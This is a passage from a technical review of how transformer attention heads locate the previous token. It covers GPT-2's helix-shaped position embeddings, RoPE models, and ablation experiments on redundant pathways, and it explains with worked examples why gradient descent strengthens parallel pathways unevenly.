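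The rise comes from how the head uses the helix. In the circular part alone, position $t$ lies at angle $\theta t$ on a circle of radius 1. A query that points at the previous position gives position $j$ the score $\cos(\theta(j-i+1))$. This is highest at the previous token, but with $\theta = 0.01$ it is only 0.00005 higher there than at the neighbouring tokens. A query that points along the tangent at $i$ gives the score $\sin(\theta(j-i))$, which rises by 0.01 per position near the current token, 200 times as much. This score peaks well ahead in the text, at positions the mask excludes.

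Yedidia suggests that the tangent is more robust because token embeddings and other components add stray contributions in the position directions, which could easily obscure a flat peak. The tangent also turns with the query, so the score has to rise steeply only near the current token, whereas a rise that is the same in every row would have to continue over all 1,024 positions.

The current token gets a low score because of its content: L2H2 gives lower scores to tokens whose vectors match the current token's, and no token matches better than the current token itself. Liu's two-token network learned the same mechanism, which rules out only the current token. In L2H2, position scores rise along the sequence, which rules out tokens before the previous one.

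These parts are not redundant. Suppose the score rises by 1.1 per token, the head subtracts 3 from the current token's score, and 100 tokens are visible. The previous token then gets 61% of the weight and the one before it gets 20%, about the ratio Yedidia measured for L2H2. Without the suppression, the current token gets 67% and the previous one falls to 22%. Without the rise, the previous token gets 1%, the same as any other earlier token.

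Yedidia found the same dark diagonal in L1H0, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7, which makes six early heads with this mechanism. They are all fairly imprecise. In L3H2, for instance, the second-highest diagonal gets about half as much weight as the previous-token one (a ratio of 0.52).

### L4H11

The scores of L4H11 have a bright line just beside the main diagonal, on the previous token, instead of a dark line on the diagonal itself. Yedidia argues that the head must be reading information from earlier layers, because a head can easily raise the score of a token that matches the current one, but not the score of the token before it.

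The bright line alone doesn't establish this, because a position-to-position term can compute the one-step shift directly. A commenter on Yedidia's helix post pointed out that a fixed rotation of the helix would let a head look back any set number of tokens. The interventions are better evidence. Blurring the position signal, which badly damaged L2H2, had very little effect when done just before L4H11, so L4H11 cannot depend on exact position vectors at that point. Yedidia also kept the original embeddings intact and prevented every fifth position from attending to the previous one in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted L4H11's pattern without any change to L4H11 itself.

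Yedidia concludes that L4H11 combines signals from the six early heads. In "the cat sat", those heads copy some information about "cat" into the residual stream at "sat". L4H11 can then form a query from the copy and match it with the original at "cat". This would also explain why its pattern is so much cleaner. Suppose the copy at "sat" is mixed in the proportions above, with 61% from the previous token and 20% from the one before. If L4H11 multiplies these proportions by about 11 to get its scores, softmax turns the gap between the two scores into an attention ratio of roughly 100 to 1. In principle, one early head would be enough for this, so the clean pattern doesn't show that L4H11 needs all six.

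Li found that L4H11's query-key matrix resembles those of heads that compare content, and suggests that such heads match the vectors of neighbouring positions. The blurring test counts against this explanation for L4H11. Matching copies with originals would also fit Li's result, because that comparison can be symmetric. "Sat" and "cat" can match equally well in both directions, since the mask prevents "cat" from attending to "sat".

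L4H11 attends less reliably to the previous token when the same token occurs twice in a row. Yedidia attributes this to the early heads, which suppress anything that matches the current token, including an identical previous token. L4H11 may add to the problem, because if the early heads copy token content, the copy matches both occurrences equally well and L4H11 cannot distinguish them. Yedidia does not say how much attention the previous token loses in such cases. But repetition would not affect a separate pathway based purely on position, so if L4H11 has one, it is too weak to compensate.

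### Chain or redundancy?

Yedidia's three main interventions remove different things:

| Intervention | Effect on L2H2 | Effect on L4H11 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the original position embeddings in tens | Almost none | Almost none |
| Average the position signal just before the head in tens | Severe | Slight |
| Block attention to the previous token at every fifth position in layers 0 to 3 | Not reported | Severe |

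The first row shows that something else can produce the pattern when the exact embeddings are gone, but this alone does not prove redundancy. The exact embeddings would also have to be enough to produce the pattern when that other source is missing. The blocking test comes close to checking this for L4H11. It left the embeddings intact but stopped the early heads from reading the previous token, and the pattern failed. The exact embeddings therefore do not substitute for what the early heads supply. The first test also did not remove all position information. The blurred vectors still show roughly where a token is, which may be all the position information the early layers need.

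The experiments support a chain in which the first layers rework the position embeddings, early heads use the result to attend roughly to the previous token, and L4H11 sharpens their signal. Disrupting L2H2's input or the early heads' attention damages the next step in the chain.

Redundancy is more likely among the six early heads, which do similar things and may all feed L4H11. The blocking test can't show whether they are redundant or each contribute part of the effect, because it cut off every head in four layers at once. To find out, one would have to remove each of the six alone, all but one, and all six together, and measure L4H11's weight on the previous token each time.

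There may also be redundancy after L4H11, since Li's measurements of weight overlap link this head to three induction heads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, recovered the known induction circuits from the strongest overlaps between heads without choosing a behaviour beforehand. Yedidia tested the connection by having the model repeat "ninja turtle pirate". After "ninja", the model gave "turtle" a probability of 99%. Yedidia then altered L4H11's attention pattern so that "pirate", not "turtle", received the information that "ninja" came before it, and doubled the head's output. The model then gave "pirate" a probability of 65% and "turtle" 26%.

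Without the doubling, the change made little difference. Yedidia guesses that later layers also read the early heads' output directly, so L4H11's false signal has to outweigh their correct one. If so, the induction heads can get the same information both through L4H11 and directly from the early heads. But later components might instead have compensated for the altered signal, and Yedidia did not test the guess by removing the early heads' direct contribution. Li found that damaging L4H11's score computation raises the loss on repeated text by about half, which suggests that any second pathway only partly substitutes for L4H11.

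### Two position components in the first layer

In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) analysed the first attention layer of GPT-2 using only its weights. They wanted to know how early layers join the pieces of a split word, such as "sap" and "iens", which requires attention to tokens that are both related and close by. They used the expansion of the attention score into content and position terms, and found two separate components that favour nearby tokens.

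One component comes from the query bias and the earlier token's position vector. It rises almost steadily along the text, so the most recent visible tokens score highest. The other comes from comparing the two tokens' position vectors. It rises and falls in waves, but is also high for nearby tokens. Position vectors arranged in a helix could produce both components, since the helix's axis gives a steady rise and its circular part gives waves. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two components and applied softmax, the waves almost vanished and the weight concentrated on the nearest tokens. This prediction agreed well with the average attention weights they measured on web text for L0H7, but not for L0H1, because L0H1 gives very high scores to tokens identical to the current one, which outweighs the effect of position.

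The analysis confirms one part of Yedidia's account, that scores rising towards later positions, combined with the mask, give GPT-2 a preference for recent tokens. It adds that the rise has two sources in layer 0. It does not confirm the other part, the suppression of the current token. L0H1 does the opposite, and the analysis covers only layer 0, whereas Yedidia's early heads are in layers 1 to 3.

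It also limits what one can conclude from the blurring test. The first layer has no earlier layer to restore lost detail, so its position components must use the original embeddings. Yedidia later plotted the effect of blurring on all 144 heads. On a first look, it made little difference to most of them but mattered for L0H4 and L0H7. So GPT-2 does use exact position embeddings, but mainly in heads that Yedidia had not studied earlier.

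L0H7 combines position with content. For the token "iens", its content term ranks "sap" first among all 50,257 tokens. Across the vocabulary, this term identifies pairs that often occur together in web text with a score of 0.88, where chance is 0.5. When the previous token forms a word with the current one, position and content therefore both increase attention to it. Adler and colleagues found that L0H7 still puts 19% of its attention on the previous token in random sequences, where common pairs don't help. Position alone seems to produce a weak version of the pattern, so the two terms look more like partial contributors than redundant mechanisms.

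Kamoda and colleagues also subtracted each term from the scores in turn and measured how much the attention weights changed. Removing either position component had a relatively large effect, as did removing the comparison of contents. If the two position components were fully redundant, removing either one should have changed little, so this result again suggests that attention depends on both. However, they measured changes across the whole attention pattern, not in the weight on the previous token, and they never removed both components together. The same pair also cannot exist in every model. The steadily rising component needs a query bias, which Llama 3 and Gemma 2 lack, as Kamoda and colleagues note. Both components need position vectors in the residual stream, which models with rotary encoding do not have.

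## Do models with rotary position encoding also use several pathways?

Models with RoPE have to find the previous token without the position vectors that GPT-2's early heads use. Experiments on Pythia, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models show that these models have more than one source of position information, but few experiments test whether one source can replace another.

### Nearly constant queries and keys

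Cheng and colleagues searched Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for heads that attend at a fixed distance. They counted a head if it put on average at least 10% of its attention on one distance, across 500 texts of 6,000 tokens each. They left out the first four tokens, which attract unusually high attention. All three models had such heads for distances of less than five tokens.

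When Cheng and colleagues replaced ordinary text with random tokens, most of these heads still put more than half of their attention weight at the same distance, and that weight was generally about as high as before or higher. Random text contains no common word pairs, so the heads don't need such pairs to attend at that distance.

To see how much the heads depend on content, Cheng and colleagues collected each head's queries and keys before rotation and measured what share of the vectors' total squared length lies along a single direction. If this share is 100%, all the vectors lie on one line, and the matrix that contains them has rank one. In each model, the share averaged more than 90% for the queries or the keys of the fixed-distance heads and was lower in other heads. The lengths of the vectors also varied little from token to token.

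If either the queries or the keys are constant, the head cannot match tokens. If every key is the same vector $\bar k$, for example, the score is $q_i^\top R^{\,j-i}\,\bar k$, where $R^{\,j-i}$ is the rotation for that offset, and it does not depend on the token at $j$. Such a head could not compare a copy of the previous token with the original, as L4H11 in GPT-2 seems to do. But a share of 90% leaves a remainder about a third as long as the constant part, since $\sqrt{0.1/0.9} \approx 0.33$, and this remainder could support a weaker comparison of contents. Testing whether it could produce the pattern alone would require deleting the constant part, which Cheng and colleagues did not do.

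They tested which rotation speeds matter. In Qwen, each query and key has 64 two-dimensional chunks, which they sorted into fast, medium and slow. They left six chunks from one group unrotated and recomputed the attention weights. The weight at the head's usual distance fell most when the unrotated chunks were fast, mildly when they were medium and least when they were slow. So chunks of different speeds contribute to the head's positional attention within a single pathway. Because most chunks in each group were still rotated, the test can't show whether the fast chunks alone would be enough.

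Cheng and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can build a previous-token head of this kind. Their simplified transformer has two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. Given pairs of inputs and labels, it must predict the label of a final input, which requires connecting each label with the input just before it. After training, the first layer puts nearly all of its attention weight on the previous token, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for sequences of $N$ tokens. The second layer then learns to find the earlier input that matches the last one.

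The proof makes strong assumptions. Every embedding contains the same constant vector, and the sum of the fast chunks' cosines has a sharp peak at one offset and is nearly flat elsewhere. The first layer's queries and keys can read only the constant vector, its key weights are fixed, and the two layers train one after the other. The theorem therefore shows that rotation is sufficient and that training can learn to use it. It can't show whether training would also build a content-based pathway, because the first layer has no weights for one.

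### Removing the directional part of RoPE

Li compared previous-token heads in seven models and found that their query-key weights differ with the position encoding. Li used the imaginary parts of the eigenvalues of each head's combined query-key matrix to measure how much the matrix acts like a rotation. In the three models with RoPE, the five strongest previous-token heads ranked high on this measure, with a median percentile of 79 to 89 within their model. In the four models with learned position embeddings or ALiBi, the median was 14 to 26. This suggests that RoPE models usually find the previous token through rotation, but it doesn't rule out a second pathway in the same head.

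Li then removed part of the rotation's effect. The score that one RoPE chunk contributes has the form

$$a\cos(g\Delta) + b\sin(g\Delta)$$

where $\Delta = i - j$ is the offset, $g$ is the angle by which the chunk turns per token, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the query and the key. The cosine is the same for one step back and one step ahead, but the sine changes sign, so only the second term distinguishes the two directions. Li set this term to zero in one head at a time and measured the loss on repeated random sequences, which a model can predict only with the help of induction heads. In each model, the largest effect came from one of the two strongest previous-token heads:

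| Model | Head with the largest effect | Rank as a previous-token head | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | L5H2 | 1st of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | L1H11 | 1st of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | L14H26 | 2nd of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

Between 92% and 99% of heads changed the loss by less than 0.01, including other strong previous-token heads, whose effect was about zero. Li considers this consistent with redundancy among several heads.

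When Li altered L5H2 and left all the other heads intact, the loss still rose fourfold, so the other heads cannot replace it. L5H2 might be able to replace any one of the other previous-token heads, which would make the redundancy one-sided. But those heads might also contribute nothing to induction, with or without L5H2. In Llama-3-8B, for instance, the strongest previous-token head is in the first layer, which Li considers too early to feed the induction heads. Altering all the other previous-token heads together, with L5H2 intact, would show whether L5H2 works without them.

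The result for L5H2 is also evidence against a backup pathway within the head. Removing the directional term flattened the peak in the head's scores at the previous token. Pythia rotates only a quarter of the dimensions of each query and key, so the removal left content comparison in the other three quarters unchanged, but this did not preserve the peak.

A head doesn't need the directional term in principle, because the causal mask hides later tokens. If the cosine terms give equally high scores to the tokens one step back and one step ahead, the mask leaves only the previous one. Li's small models learned this solution when training penalised the directional term. They took about 1.4 times as long as unrestricted models to learn the task, and their previous-token heads still had a score peak in the right place. L5H2 had not learned this solution as a backup.

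*Deconstructing Positional Information* tested small RoPE models on a synthetic task and found that positional work was even more concentrated. In models with six or eight layers, a single early head did nearly all of it, and ablating any other head made little difference. Ablating that head caused a large drop in performance, so no other head could take over its role.

### Absolute position in Llama, Qwen and Mistral

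In real models, attention depends on absolute position as well as on the offset between tokens, so a head can treat the same two neighbouring tokens differently at positions 50 and 51 than at 100 and 101. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured this dependence in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, using 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each.

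For each head, they sampled 4,000 pairs of positions and fitted two statistical models to the head's attention. The baseline has a separate free number for every offset, so it captures any effect of distance, whatever its shape. The full model adds the absolute positions $i$ and $j$. Their measure, which they call leakage, is the gain in explained variance:

$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{base}}$$

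Averaged over heads, absolute position explained only 1.4 percentage points of the variation beyond what distance explained in Llama, 1.5 in Qwen and 1.8 in Mistral, although the gain reached 24 points in one Mistral head.

Softmax and the causal mask cause part of this leakage. A head's score may depend only on distance, but the resulting weight also depends on how many tokens share the total. For example, if the score falls by 1 with each step back, the previous token gets 27% of the weight when two tokens are visible and 23% when five are, and its weight hardly changes after that. Softmax divides all of a query's weights by the same number, so this effect cannot make a head favour the previous token over the others. It could at most give later heads a position signal to use.

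The other source is the residual stream, whose positional signals enter the queries and keys. To separate the two sources, Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask from every layer without retraining, so every token could attend to all 256 tokens. They attributed the leakage that disappeared to the mask and what remained to the residual stream.

Leakage is by far the largest at the first five query positions, where the mask's share is 62% in Llama, 80% in Qwen and 49% in Mistral. Over the next seven positions, leakage is about a quarter as large. It then roughly halves, and after about 25 tokens it is small. This fits the softmax explanation, because one more visible token makes less difference when many are already visible.

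The mask's share looks quite different depending on how one calculates it:

| Mask's share of the leakage | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five query positions | 62% | 80% | 49% |
| All position ranges added up | 39% | 80% | 35% |
| Average over layers | 38% | 79% | 34% |
| Whole model | 64% | 91% | 88% |

The second row comes from adding up the leakage that Ruscio and colleagues report for seven ranges of positions, with and without the mask. It nearly matches the average over layers, so the analyses by position and by layer agree, but the whole-model figures are inconsistent with both. In Llama, the residual stream's share is between 50% and 70% in every layer. Each layer has the same number of heads, so the share for the whole model should also fall in that range, but the reported figure is 35%. Qwen has the same discrepancy. Weighting the layers differently can't explain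 it, and Ruscio and colleagues don't resolve it. As a result, the mask could be responsible for a third of the leakage in Mistral or for nearly nine tenths.

All these shares also depend on the assumption that the two contributions add up. Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, because removing the mask lets tokens attend to later ones and so changes the residual stream too. In Llama, leakage at positions 5 to 49 is slightly higher without the mask than with it, which would give the mask a negative share there.

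It is also unclear what they measured. They define leakage in terms of attention scores, but their figures probably describe the attention weights after softmax. Removing the mask roughly halved the first layer's leakage in Mistral, and the mask cannot affect scores in that layer because its inputs are only token embeddings.

Ruscio and colleagues trace part of the residual-stream component to the first token. Under the causal mask, this token can attend only to itself. Llama and Mistral start every text with the same special token, so its vector at each layer is the same in every text, and later heads can attend to it from any position. Replacing the start token's embedding with that of a random token removed 40% of the remaining leakage at the first five positions in Llama. However, the mask had been removed for this test, so the first token could attend to all the others. Replacing its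 vector at every layer with an average taken from the middle of the same text increased the leakage by 28%. The first token affects the leakage, but these results don't establish how.

The leakage also has no single location. In Llama-3.2-1B, deleting the direction in the residual stream that best predicts position reduced the leakage by 3%. Ablating the 52 heads that attend most to the first token reduced it by 8%, while ablating 52 random heads reduced it by 17%. Many components might carry copies of the same information, or each might add a little to the leakage.

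The mask and the residual stream both contribute to leakage, but the experiments don't show that either can replace the other. Ruscio and colleagues never removed the residual-stream component while keeping the mask. Since leakage measures how attention varies with absolute position, a perfect previous-token head would have almost none.

### Removing the position encoding from a trained model

Removing RoPE is a more direct test of whether other pathways can replace it. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on 14 billion tokens, then removed RoPE from every layer and trained it on 2 billion more. Its final perplexity was the same as that of a model that kept RoPE for all 16 billion tokens, and lower than that of a model that never had a position encoding. They also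 removed RoPE from a SmolLM model with 360 million parameters that had been trained on 600 billion tokens. After less than 5 billion tokens of retraining, it regained more than 95% of its performance on six benchmarks.

*Reversible Foundations* (2026) applies the method to a model with 120 billion parameters. The loss rose by about 0.12 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) and recovered quickly. That increase raises perplexity by only about 13%. If it was measured before any retraining, other pathways must already have supplied most of the position information the model needed. But the model lost only its "main" position encoding, so another encoding may have remained.

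These experiments show that a language model can work without RoPE after retraining, with the causal mask as its remaining source of information about token order, but not that it had a spare pathway beforehand. Five billion tokens is less than 1% of SmolLM's original training, but it is enough to learn a positional pattern from scratch. Li found that the main previous-token head in Pythia-410m formed within the first 4 billion tokens of training.

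Pythia was trained with RoPE, and Gelberg and colleagues show that previous-token attention develops more slowly without a position encoding. At the start of training, all token embeddings are nearly alike, so attention is nearly uniform and the gradients towards a positional pattern are small. A trained model's embeddings already differ, so this obstacle may not slow it down when it relearns the pattern.

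Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, avoided the problem of relearning by switching off rotations without retraining. They studied four RoPE models that cut images into patches and treat each patch as a token. These models have no causal mask, so the rotations are their only source of position information. With all rotations off, a probe could not predict a patch's row or column better than chance.

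They also left the rotations on in only the first six or only the last six of the twelve layers, which gives all four measurements needed to test for redundancy. The performance measure is how closely the similarity between two patches' vectors follows their distance in the image, scaled so that the intact model scores 1 and a model without rotations scores 0.

| Layers with rotations | Model trained with the naver recipe (ViT-B) | DINOv3 |
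|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 1 | 1 |
| First six only | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Last six only | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Across all four models, rotations in the last six layers alone restored 50% to 71% of the spatial structure, so the two halves of the network can partly replace each other. But both halves use the same mechanism, and Mannes and colleagues measured structure in the residual stream, not attention patterns. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a different mechanism could replace RoPE in a language model.

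When Ruscio and colleagues switched off every rotation in Llama, Qwen and Mistral, without retraining and with the causal mask in place, leakage rose to 2.1 to 3.2 times its usual level. Shuffling the rotation speeds among the chunks had a similar effect. The residual stream evidently contains position information that heads can use without RoPE. But leakage is a share of the variation in attention, so it can grow simply because distance explains less of the rest. Ruscio and colleagues did not report how much weight previous-token heads still put on the previous token, which would show whether this information can replace the rotations. Li's narrower intervention suggests that it cannot replace them in Pythia-410m's L5H2.

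## Why does gradient descent strengthen more than one pathway?

During training, every pathway that could lower the loss receives a gradient at the same time. Suppose the model would predict better if a head attended more to the previous token. The loss then falls when the previous token's attention score $s$ rises, whichever pathway raises it. For a weight $\theta$ that belongs only to pathway A, the chain rule gives

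$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\,\frac{\partial s_A}{\partial \theta}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $s_A$ is what pathway A adds to the score. The first factor is the same for every pathway. Gradient descent has no step that compares the pathways and keeps the best one. It strengthens all of them until the error is gone, and the final strength of each depends on how fast it grew in the meantime.

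### Two pathways with a common target

The simplest model has two pathways with strengths $w_1$ and $w_2$, which should add up to 1. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2$. Each strength is a product of $N$ factors, because a signal in a network usually passes through several weight matrices in turn. If a pathway's factors start equal, they receive equal gradients and stay equal, so $w = a^N$, where $a$ is the value of each factor.

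Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, each factor grows at the rate $r\,a^{N-1}$, where $r = 1 - w_1 - w_2$ is the remaining error. The strength $w$ changes $N a^{N-1}$ times as fast as $a$ does, so

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = N a^{2N-2}\, r = N\, w^{\,2 - 2/N}\, r$$

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this law for deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of weight matrices. They also trained networks with two weight matrices, starting from small random weights. The learning curves were reasonably close to the prediction, even when the network had a nonlinearity, though Saxe and colleagues expect that agreement to depend on the task.

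The error $r$ is the same for both pathways, so it affects how long training takes but not how the pathways divide the target. The division depends only on $N$ and on the starting strengths. With starts of 0.01 and 0.02, it comes out as follows:

| Factors per pathway | Growth rate is proportional to | What stays constant | Final strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $r$ | $w_2 - w_1$ | 0.495 and 0.505 |
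| 2 | $w\,r$ | $w_2 / w_1$ | 0.33 and 0.67 |
| 3 | $w^{4/3}\,r$ | $w_1^{-1/3} - w_2^{-1/3}$ | 0.12 and 0.88 |
| 4 | $w^{3/2}\,r$ | $w_1^{-1/2} - w_2^{-1/2}$ | 0.06 and 0.94 |

With one factor, both pathways grow by the same amount, and the initial gap of 0.01 hardly matters by the end. With two, each pathway grows in proportion to its strength, so their ratio stays at 1 to 2. With three or more, the stronger pathway grows faster relative to its strength, so the ratio widens and the stronger pathway removes most of the error before the weaker one has grown much. Adding more factors makes the final strengths more unequal, but they approach 0.02 and 0.98 as $N$ grows without limit.

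Gradient descent strengthens the weaker pathway in every row of the table, but none of these pairs is redundant. The two strengths add up to exactly 1, so removing either pathway leaves the total below 1. With one factor, the total is split between the two pathways, while with four factors, nearly all of it comes from one.

### Counting the factors in attention

T5's relative encoding adds learned offsets directly to the attention score, so this pathway has one learned factor. A position-to-position term with fixed sine and cosine vectors has two, the query matrix and the key matrix. In a head with RoPE, a query bias and a key bias could supply the constant parts of the queries and keys, which would also give two learned factors.

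GPT-2 has more learned factors because it also learns its position vectors. The position-to-position term $p_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, p_j$ is a product of four learned factors, and the query-bias term $b_Q^\top W_K\, p_j$ is a product of three. A pathway through an earlier head adds that head's value and output matrices, and it doesn't help until that head has a suitable attention pattern.

The growth law applies to attention only by analogy, because it describes separate chains of numbers with no softmax between them. If it held exactly, two learned offset biases would share a positional pattern about equally, two query-key products would keep their initial ratio, and one of two longer pathways would take over. But the pathways in a real head also overlap. The two position components that Kamoda and colleagues found in GPT-2's first layer use the same key matrix and position vectors, so training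 that strengthens one can also strengthen the other.

### Experiments with parallel pathways

Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (*Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, 2022) trained networks that sum the outputs of two parallel pathways, each a chain of weight matrices. The networks had to learn which of 15 properties belong to each of eight items. This task splits into independent features, and for each feature the two pathways' strengths must add up to a target, as in the example above.

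With two weight matrices per pathway, each pathway learned about half of each feature. With three or four, the split was uneven, and with seven, each of the strongest features was concentrated in one pathway or the other. Which pathway learned a given feature depended on the random starting weights. Networks with common nonlinearities showed the same trend. Shi and colleagues base all of these results on individual training runs and give no statistics across many runs.

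They also prove that infinitely wide pathways share every feature equally. Random differences between the starting weights average out in a wide enough layer, so the two pathways start in the same state and stay identical throughout training. In a network of finite width, small differences remain, and depth amplifies them.

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, showed how much the outcome depends on early training. They gave two four-layer pathways nearly identical starting weights, then froze one for 150 epochs (passes through the training data). The frozen pathway still contributed its output, but its weights could not change.

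When one pathway was frozen at the start of training, the other learned all the features, and the frozen one learned none of them even after it was unfrozen. Freezing it from epoch 400 affected only the four weakest features, which the network had not yet learned. Freezing it from epoch 750 made almost no difference, and both pathways ended up with equal shares of every feature. The growth law explains why four-layer pathways can share equally here. With four factors and starting values of 0.0100 and 0.0101, the final strengths are 0.48 and 0.52.

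The law also explains the effect of the early freeze. Suppose the stronger pathway in the worked example is frozen at 0.02 until the weaker one has grown from 0.01 to 0.04. With four factors, the weaker pathway then ends at 0.90 instead of 0.06. In calculations for pathways with 2 to 13 layers, Kleinman and colleagues found that an early freeze of fixed length shifted more of a feature to the unfrozen pathway when the pathways were deeper.

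In another experiment, they froze one pathway for the first 200 epochs and permanently prevented the other from representing one of the features. The frozen pathway later learned only that feature, because no error remained on the others. Removing one pathway restores an error signal that can train another, which may explain the substitutes that Li's penalised transformers learned and those that Gelberg and colleagues' models learned after losing RoPE.

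### How the starting weights decide the outcome

Smaller initial weights can make the final split more or less even, depending on how many factors each pathway has. If the two pathways start a hundred times weaker, at 0.0001 and 0.0002, the one-factor pair ends almost exactly equal, the two-factor pair still ends at 0.33 and 0.67, and the three-factor pair ends at 0.006 and 0.994. When every factor is small, the pathways take longer to reach the target, so the stronger one has more time to pull ahead.

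Deep pathways can end up with more equal strengths if only one factor in each starts small. In the equations of Shi and colleagues, a pathway's last factor starts near zero while all the others start at 1. With four factors and the same starting strengths of 0.01 and 0.02, their equations give final strengths of about 0.49 and 0.51, compared with 0.06 and 0.94 when all the factors in a pathway start equal. At first only the last factor changes much, so each pathway grows as if it had a single factor. Depth matters only when the target is large enough for the other factors to grow as well. For a target of 10, Shi and colleagues found that deep pathways divided a feature more unevenly when the random differences between their starting weights were larger.

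So a pathway's number of layers does not settle whether it will share or take over, and neither does its initial strength. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, show that the balance between its factors matters too. They treat each of two hidden neurons as a pathway whose strength is the product of an output weight $a$ and an input weight $b$ (in general, the length of a vector of input weights). The difference $\lambda = a^2 - b^2$ stays constant during gradient flow. For inputs scaled to have uncorrelated components of equal variance, the pathway's strength $w = ab$ grows at the rate

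$$\frac{dw}{dt} = (a^2 + b^2)\, r = \sqrt{\lambda^2 + 4w^2}\; r$$

If the factors are equal, $\lambda$ is zero and growth follows the earlier law, in which a weak pathway grows slowly. An unbalanced pathway grows at a rate of at least $|\lambda|\, r$, even when its strength is near zero. Suppose two pathways both start at 0.01, one as $0.1 \times 0.1$ and the other as $1 \times 0.01$. The unbalanced pathway initially grows 50 times as fast and ends at 0.96, while the balanced one ends at 0.04. One two-factor pathway can therefore end up much stronger than another even when their initial strengths are equal.

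Jarvis and colleagues call a network specialised if one pathway finishes learning before the other begins. They varied the starting weights, always keeping the output weight larger than the input weights, and found a sharp transition to specialisation. Specialisation became more likely as the faster pathway became more unbalanced relative to the slower one, and less likely as the slower pathway became more unbalanced. Goldt and colleagues had reported that networks with sigmoidal neurons specialise and networks with ReLU neurons do not, but by choosing different initial weights, Jarvis and colleagues trained a ReLU network that specialised and a sigmoidal one that did not.

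The same imbalance can arise within an attention head. If a query bias starts at zero but the key matrix does not, the pathway that combines them has no initial strength but begins to grow immediately. It can overtake a pathway that starts out stronger but whose factors are all small.

### Pathways that are shorter or serve more purposes

The worked example gives both pathways the same number of factors, but sources of position information differ in how many factors they need. Suppose a learned offset bias with one factor competes with a query-key product with two equal factors, and both start at 0.01. The bias ends at about 0.94 and the product at 0.06. The result would be nearly the same if the bias started at zero, because its growth rate does not depend on its current strength.

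In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe the same bias towards short pathways in deeper networks. When a three-layer pathway and a seven-layer pathway start at the same scale, the shorter one grows much faster early in training, although a large step size can later even out the division between them. Kim and Lee did not study attention, but they say their analysis should be extended to multi-head attention.

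Pathways also differ in how many tasks they serve. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) studied networks with several groups of inputs and outputs. Switches set in advance, called gates, open a route from one input group to one output group at a time, so ten groups on each side give 100 routes. A hidden layer can serve one route or all of them, and either arrangement can solve the task.

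A hidden layer that serves all 100 routes receives a gradient from every training example, while one that serves a single route receives a gradient from only one example in 100. When the two layers are equally strong, the weights of the fully shared layer therefore grow 100 times as fast. If a network has both kinds of layer, the shared pathway removes most of the error before the separate pathways have grown much.

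Saxe and colleagues tested this by training on only some of the routes and measuring the error on the rest, since only a shared hidden layer lets the network handle routes it has never seen. The error on unseen routes became low when training covered about 40% of all routes. They found about the same threshold with rotated and scrambled versions of two standard image datasets. Networks generalized to unseen routes only when their initial weights were small. Those with large initial weights also learned every route in the training data, but they relied on random connections that barely changed during training and formed no shared representation.

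If the same reasoning applies to transformers, gradient descent should favour GPT-2's position vectors over a bias that belongs to one head. Every head that needs position information, in any layer, can contribute to the gradient on those vectors, whereas a head's query bias receives a gradient only through that head. Sharing the vectors could offset the disadvantage of having more factors. Nobody in this line of work has measured the two effects in an attention layer.

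### What softmax changes

With softmax, a higher score for the previous token always increases its attention weight a little, so no score makes the error exactly zero, and the pathways that raise the score can keep growing. If the target were a fixed score instead, the pathways would stop growing once their strengths added up to it, and redundancy could not develop.

Suppose again that ten tokens are visible and every score is zero except the previous token's, which is $w_1 + w_2$. Let the loss be the negative logarithm of the previous token's attention weight. The remaining error $r$ is then one minus that weight. It still multiplies both growth rates equally, so the same quantities stay constant as in the worked example, but the total now keeps rising. This table shows the two pathways, again with starts of 0.01 and 0.02, at the point where the total score has reached 12:

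| Factors per pathway | Strengths | Attention weight, stronger pathway alone | Attention weight, weaker pathway alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 and 6.0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 8.0 and 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 11.6 and 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 11.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

With neither pathway, the weight is 0.10. The one-factor pathways have become redundant because training continued after the pattern had formed. The two-factor pathways are nearly redundant, and the weaker one alone gives a weight of 0.98 once the total reaches 18. Pathways with three or four factors do not become redundant however long training continues, because the weaker one's strength cannot rise above 1.14 with three factors or 0.12 with four unless the two start closer together.

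Gradient flow is also very slow at this stage. In the two-factor case, reaching a total of 12 takes about 110 times as long as reaching 6, because little error remains to drive further growth. A real language model's loss depends on its predictions, so increasing attention to the previous token lowers the loss only where it improves those predictions. The example still shows that the number of factors affects whether softmax makes pathways that share a load redundant.

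### Adaptive optimisers

The growth law assumes that each weight changes in proportion to its gradient. But developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar adaptive optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. Weights with small gradients therefore change nearly as fast as weights with large ones.

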